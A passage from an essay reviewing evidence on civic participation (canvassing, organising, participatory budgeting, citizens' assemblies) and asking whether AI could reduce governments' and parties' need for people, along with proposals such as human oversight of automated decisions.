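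Canvassing may also work less well outside the United States. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* (2016) combined European experiments and estimated that canvassing raised turnout by 0.8 percentage points among people reached, compared with 2.5 points in the American studies it used. The European estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers also sent students to encourage people to vote in Copenhagen and found no effect there.

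Even by the American figures, visiting every voter before a national election and reaching 30% of them would raise turnout by less than one point. Canvassing therefore can't explain much of the recent rebound in American voting. Gerber, Green and a colleague later found that New Haven residents whom canvassers had visited were also more likely to vote the following year, so the habit may last. But none of these experiments measured whether officials behaved better afterwards.

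### Training people to lead

Most canvassers ask a person for one vote and never come back, but some organisations want people to stay involved. *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), by the political scientist Hahrie Han, compares chapters of two national associations, some with many active members and some with few. All the chapters asked people to do easy things, such as signing a petition. The most active chapters then gave volunteers responsibility, had them work with other people and coached them afterwards. This is slow, because teaching a newcomer to run a meeting takes longer than running it yourself.

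Han, Ganz and three colleagues also surveyed local groups of the Sierra Club, an American environmental federation, and their volunteer leaders. In *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010), they report that groups were better at winning public recognition, involving members and developing leaders when they had committed activists, a busy programme and leaders who worked as a team. Money and a sympathetic community also helped. Because this was a survey, it can't show whether good leadership made groups succeed or success attracted good leaders.

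Han's later field experiments are stronger evidence about participation. In them, people were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an organisation had first built some relationship with them.

There is less evidence about correcting institutions. In *Prisms of the People* (2021), Han, Elizabeth McKenna and Michelle Oyakawa examine groups that gained political power by developing their members. One was a faith-based coalition in Cincinnati that helped win a tax for preschool education in 2016. They chose the groups for their success, so the book shows how such organising can work but not how often it does.

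### Letting residents decide

People have more reason to come to a meeting if they can decide something there. In 1989, after the Workers' Party won control of Porto Alegre in southern Brazil, the city began letting residents set priorities for much of its investment spending. Neighbourhood assemblies ranked needs such as drains and paving, elected delegates to negotiate the final list, and checked the city's progress on the previous year's projects. Attendance grew from under 1,000 people in 1990 to well over 10,000 by the end of the decade.

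Many other Brazilian cities copied this system, known as participatory budgeting. Sónia Gonçalves (2014) compared municipalities between 1990 and 2004 and found that those using it moved about 2–3% of their budgets into health and sanitation. Their infant mortality fell by one or two more deaths per 1,000 infants than in municipalities without it, or about 5–10% of the 1990 rate. Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler (2014) found similar benefits in Brazil's larger cities, which were greater where the system had lasted longer.

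Of all these remedies, participatory budgeting has the most direct evidence that institutions served people better. The mayors who adopted it may have cared more about poor neighbourhoods anyway. Both studies tried to account for this, but no one randomly assigned cities to adopt it. The budgeting meetings seem to have achieved more than the meetings about roads in Indonesian villages, perhaps because participants had a say over the next year's spending.

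Mayors could also take that power back. The Workers' Party lost Porto Alegre in 2004, later administrations gave the process less support, and the city suspended it in 2017.

Ireland's constitution had effectively banned abortion since 1983, and politicians were reluctant to address the issue. In 2016 the government set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people chosen to resemble the population, with a judge as chair. They heard from experts and campaigners over several weekends, and 64% voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

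Public opinion had been changing for years, so the referendum might have passed without the assembly. The assembly may have helped mainly by showing politicians that they could safely hold a referendum. But assemblies don't always predict the public's view. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly's work, although the government had changed the proposed wording. Assemblies also involve very few people directly, so they help correct mistakes mainly by putting a neglected question before the rest of the public.

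### Would governments and parties still want people?

The US government built up associations during the First World War because it needed their help. A government that could use AI for much of that work would have less reason to build them up again.

Political parties may lose interest in volunteers sooner. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study estimating that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with chatbots, compared with $100 with traditional methods. Traditional methods still work better on a large scale. If that changes, parties could save money by recruiting fewer volunteers.

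Election laws are more durable, because they don't depend on the government needing people's labour. Laws that make voting compulsory or put several elections on the same day would bring people to the polls until a legislature repealed them. But voters who face a long ballot may ask a chatbot how to vote, so higher turnout wouldn't always mean more independent judgement. These laws also can't make officials obey the result.

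Participatory budgeting depends on politicians who gain something by sharing power. The Workers' Party wanted the support of poor neighbourhoods. A mayor with an AI model that predicts what residents want might decide the assemblies are unnecessary. Even if the predictions were accurate, residents would lose the chance to change one another's minds and to check whether the drain funded last year was built.

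### Would people have the time?

If AI takes over paid work, people might not spend the extra free time on civic life. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone had depended on a factory that closed. The unemployed villagers had all day to read and organise, but they borrowed fewer library books, even after the library stopped charging, and became less active in clubs and politics.

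Marienthal was very poor, and its people hadn't chosen to stop working. Retired people with secure pensions are a more hopeful comparison, since many volunteer and most vote. Free time probably helps civic participation when people also have a secure income and a group to belong to. Otherwise people may spend it on whatever is most entertaining, as they did with some of their free time when television and broadband arrived.

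### Would they trust the caller?

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how people react to the idea of a campaign that uses AI. In the study, 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain imagined a person or a chatbot contacting them about an issue they cared about, either to inform or to persuade them.

In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and trusted the organisation behind it less. They reacted badly to open persuasion too. The use of AI reduced their stated willingness to take part in the conversation less consistently, so people may disapprove of a chatbot and still talk to it.

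Automated messages can get people to vote. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann 2020) found that reminders from Resistbot, a chatbot that helps people write to politicians, raised turnout among its users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. These people had already chosen to use Resistbot, so reminders from an unfamiliar chatbot might have less effect.

Both results involve AI that people know is AI. If campaigns use human-sounding AI voices without disclosing it, people may stop trusting human callers too, and volunteers could lose their advantage on the phone. In-person visits are harder to fake, and so are messages from friends, provided people can tell that a friend really sent them. Schneier's *AI and Voter Engagement* describes campaigns that ask supporters to recruit people they know, and cites research by groups with different politics that found this raises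 turnout. An Irish-style assembly is safer still, because officials can check who its members are and the members meet face to face.

### Would there be anything left for beginners to do?

Leadership training depends on having small jobs to give new members. Someone might start by writing the newsletter, then organise a meeting, then run for office. If AI writes the newsletter and books the hall, the association saves a few hours but loses the first steps of that training.

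Associations have more freedom than companies to keep people in jobs that AI could do, such as writing minutes, because a faster rival rarely puts an association out of business. But they would have to treat the work as training and accept that it will sometimes be worse than what AI could produce. Volunteers may also not want to do a job they know a machine could finish in a minute. They are more likely to keep wanting jobs that affect a real decision, such as negotiating with the council.

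### Proposals to keep people involved

Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost by keeping a limit, the stronger the reason to get around it.

The European Union's data protection law already lets people ask for human intervention in many fully automated decisions. The history of automated systems suggests this isn't enough. When Deanna Amato phoned about her robodebt, an officer checked the debt and still used the average that had created it. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. A reviewer who must check 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a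 half minutes for each.

Human review would be more useful if reviewers had the original records, enough time and the authority to overrule the system. Governments could also publish how often reviewers change a decision. A low rate might mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers are missing its mistakes, so an outside body would still need to recheck a random sample.

Another proposal is to reserve some roles for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But a role reserved by law can still shrink in practice. Americans have a constitutional right to a jury trial in serious criminal cases, but plea bargaining is cheaper and has replaced most trials. A law that reserves a decision for people therefore also has to limit cheaper alternatives that bypass those people.

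Public indicators could show whether people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. These measures would help people notice a change but wouldn't compel anyone to respond. Some could also mislead, since protecting people in many different situations can make a law complicated. The time between the first complaint and the correction, about twenty years for Horizon, would measure self-correction more directly.

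Support for local news would give residents an independent source of information, which they need whether or not AI helps them read it. Canada, for example, gives news companies a tax credit for employing journalists. A fixed formula like this leaves officials less room to punish a critical newspaper than a grant they can withdraw does. But studies of what places lose when newspapers close don't show that public money can restore it, and American court districts that gained online nonprofit newsrooms had no fewer corruption cases than before.

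In *The Crisis of Confidence in Public Problem-Solving*, Leighninger (2026) calls for standards for AI in public service like those that early twentieth-century reformers wrote for city planners and social workers. Such standards could prevent a lot of bad work, but they could also repeat those reformers' mistake of improving the experts while giving residents less to do. To avoid this, Leighninger also calls for citizens' assemblies and citizen-led audits. The proposals that let residents change a decision have the best historical support, but officials also have the most reason to resist them.

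### Participation that needs no rescue

Some participation isn't worth restoring. Few people would miss selling their vote for a dollar, joining a lodge that excluded people by race, or attending a chief's meeting to praise the chief. Professionals also do some civic jobs better, and most people would rather have a bridge inspected by an engineer than by a committee of neighbours.

In *What if people just prefer bowling alone?*, Pearce points out that Americans keep choosing to leave churches, unions, parties and home towns. Pearce once led a union and supports rebuilding civic life, but admits that community can be coercive. Its benefits come with long meetings, less privacy and pressure to agree. On this view, the period of high participation may have been the exception, and a decline may partly show that people are freer to say no.

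That is a good reason not to force people back into clubs, but a weaker reason to ignore the decline, because some of the harm falls on people other than those who leave. A resident who stops going to council meetings gains a free evening, but the whole town bears the risk that nobody notices a mistake.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, is more confident that people will form new groups when they need them, though its examples are anecdotes. In one, residents of Washington, DC, set up a committee to get rid of mosquitoes without toxic chemicals, which no household could do alone because the insects fly between gardens. The committee uses online maps and other tools to coordinate, but neighbours still have to take part. Nobody had to preserve an old association for this to happen. It helped that everyone could see the mosquitoes, whereas an error in a benefits system isn't visible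 to everyone.
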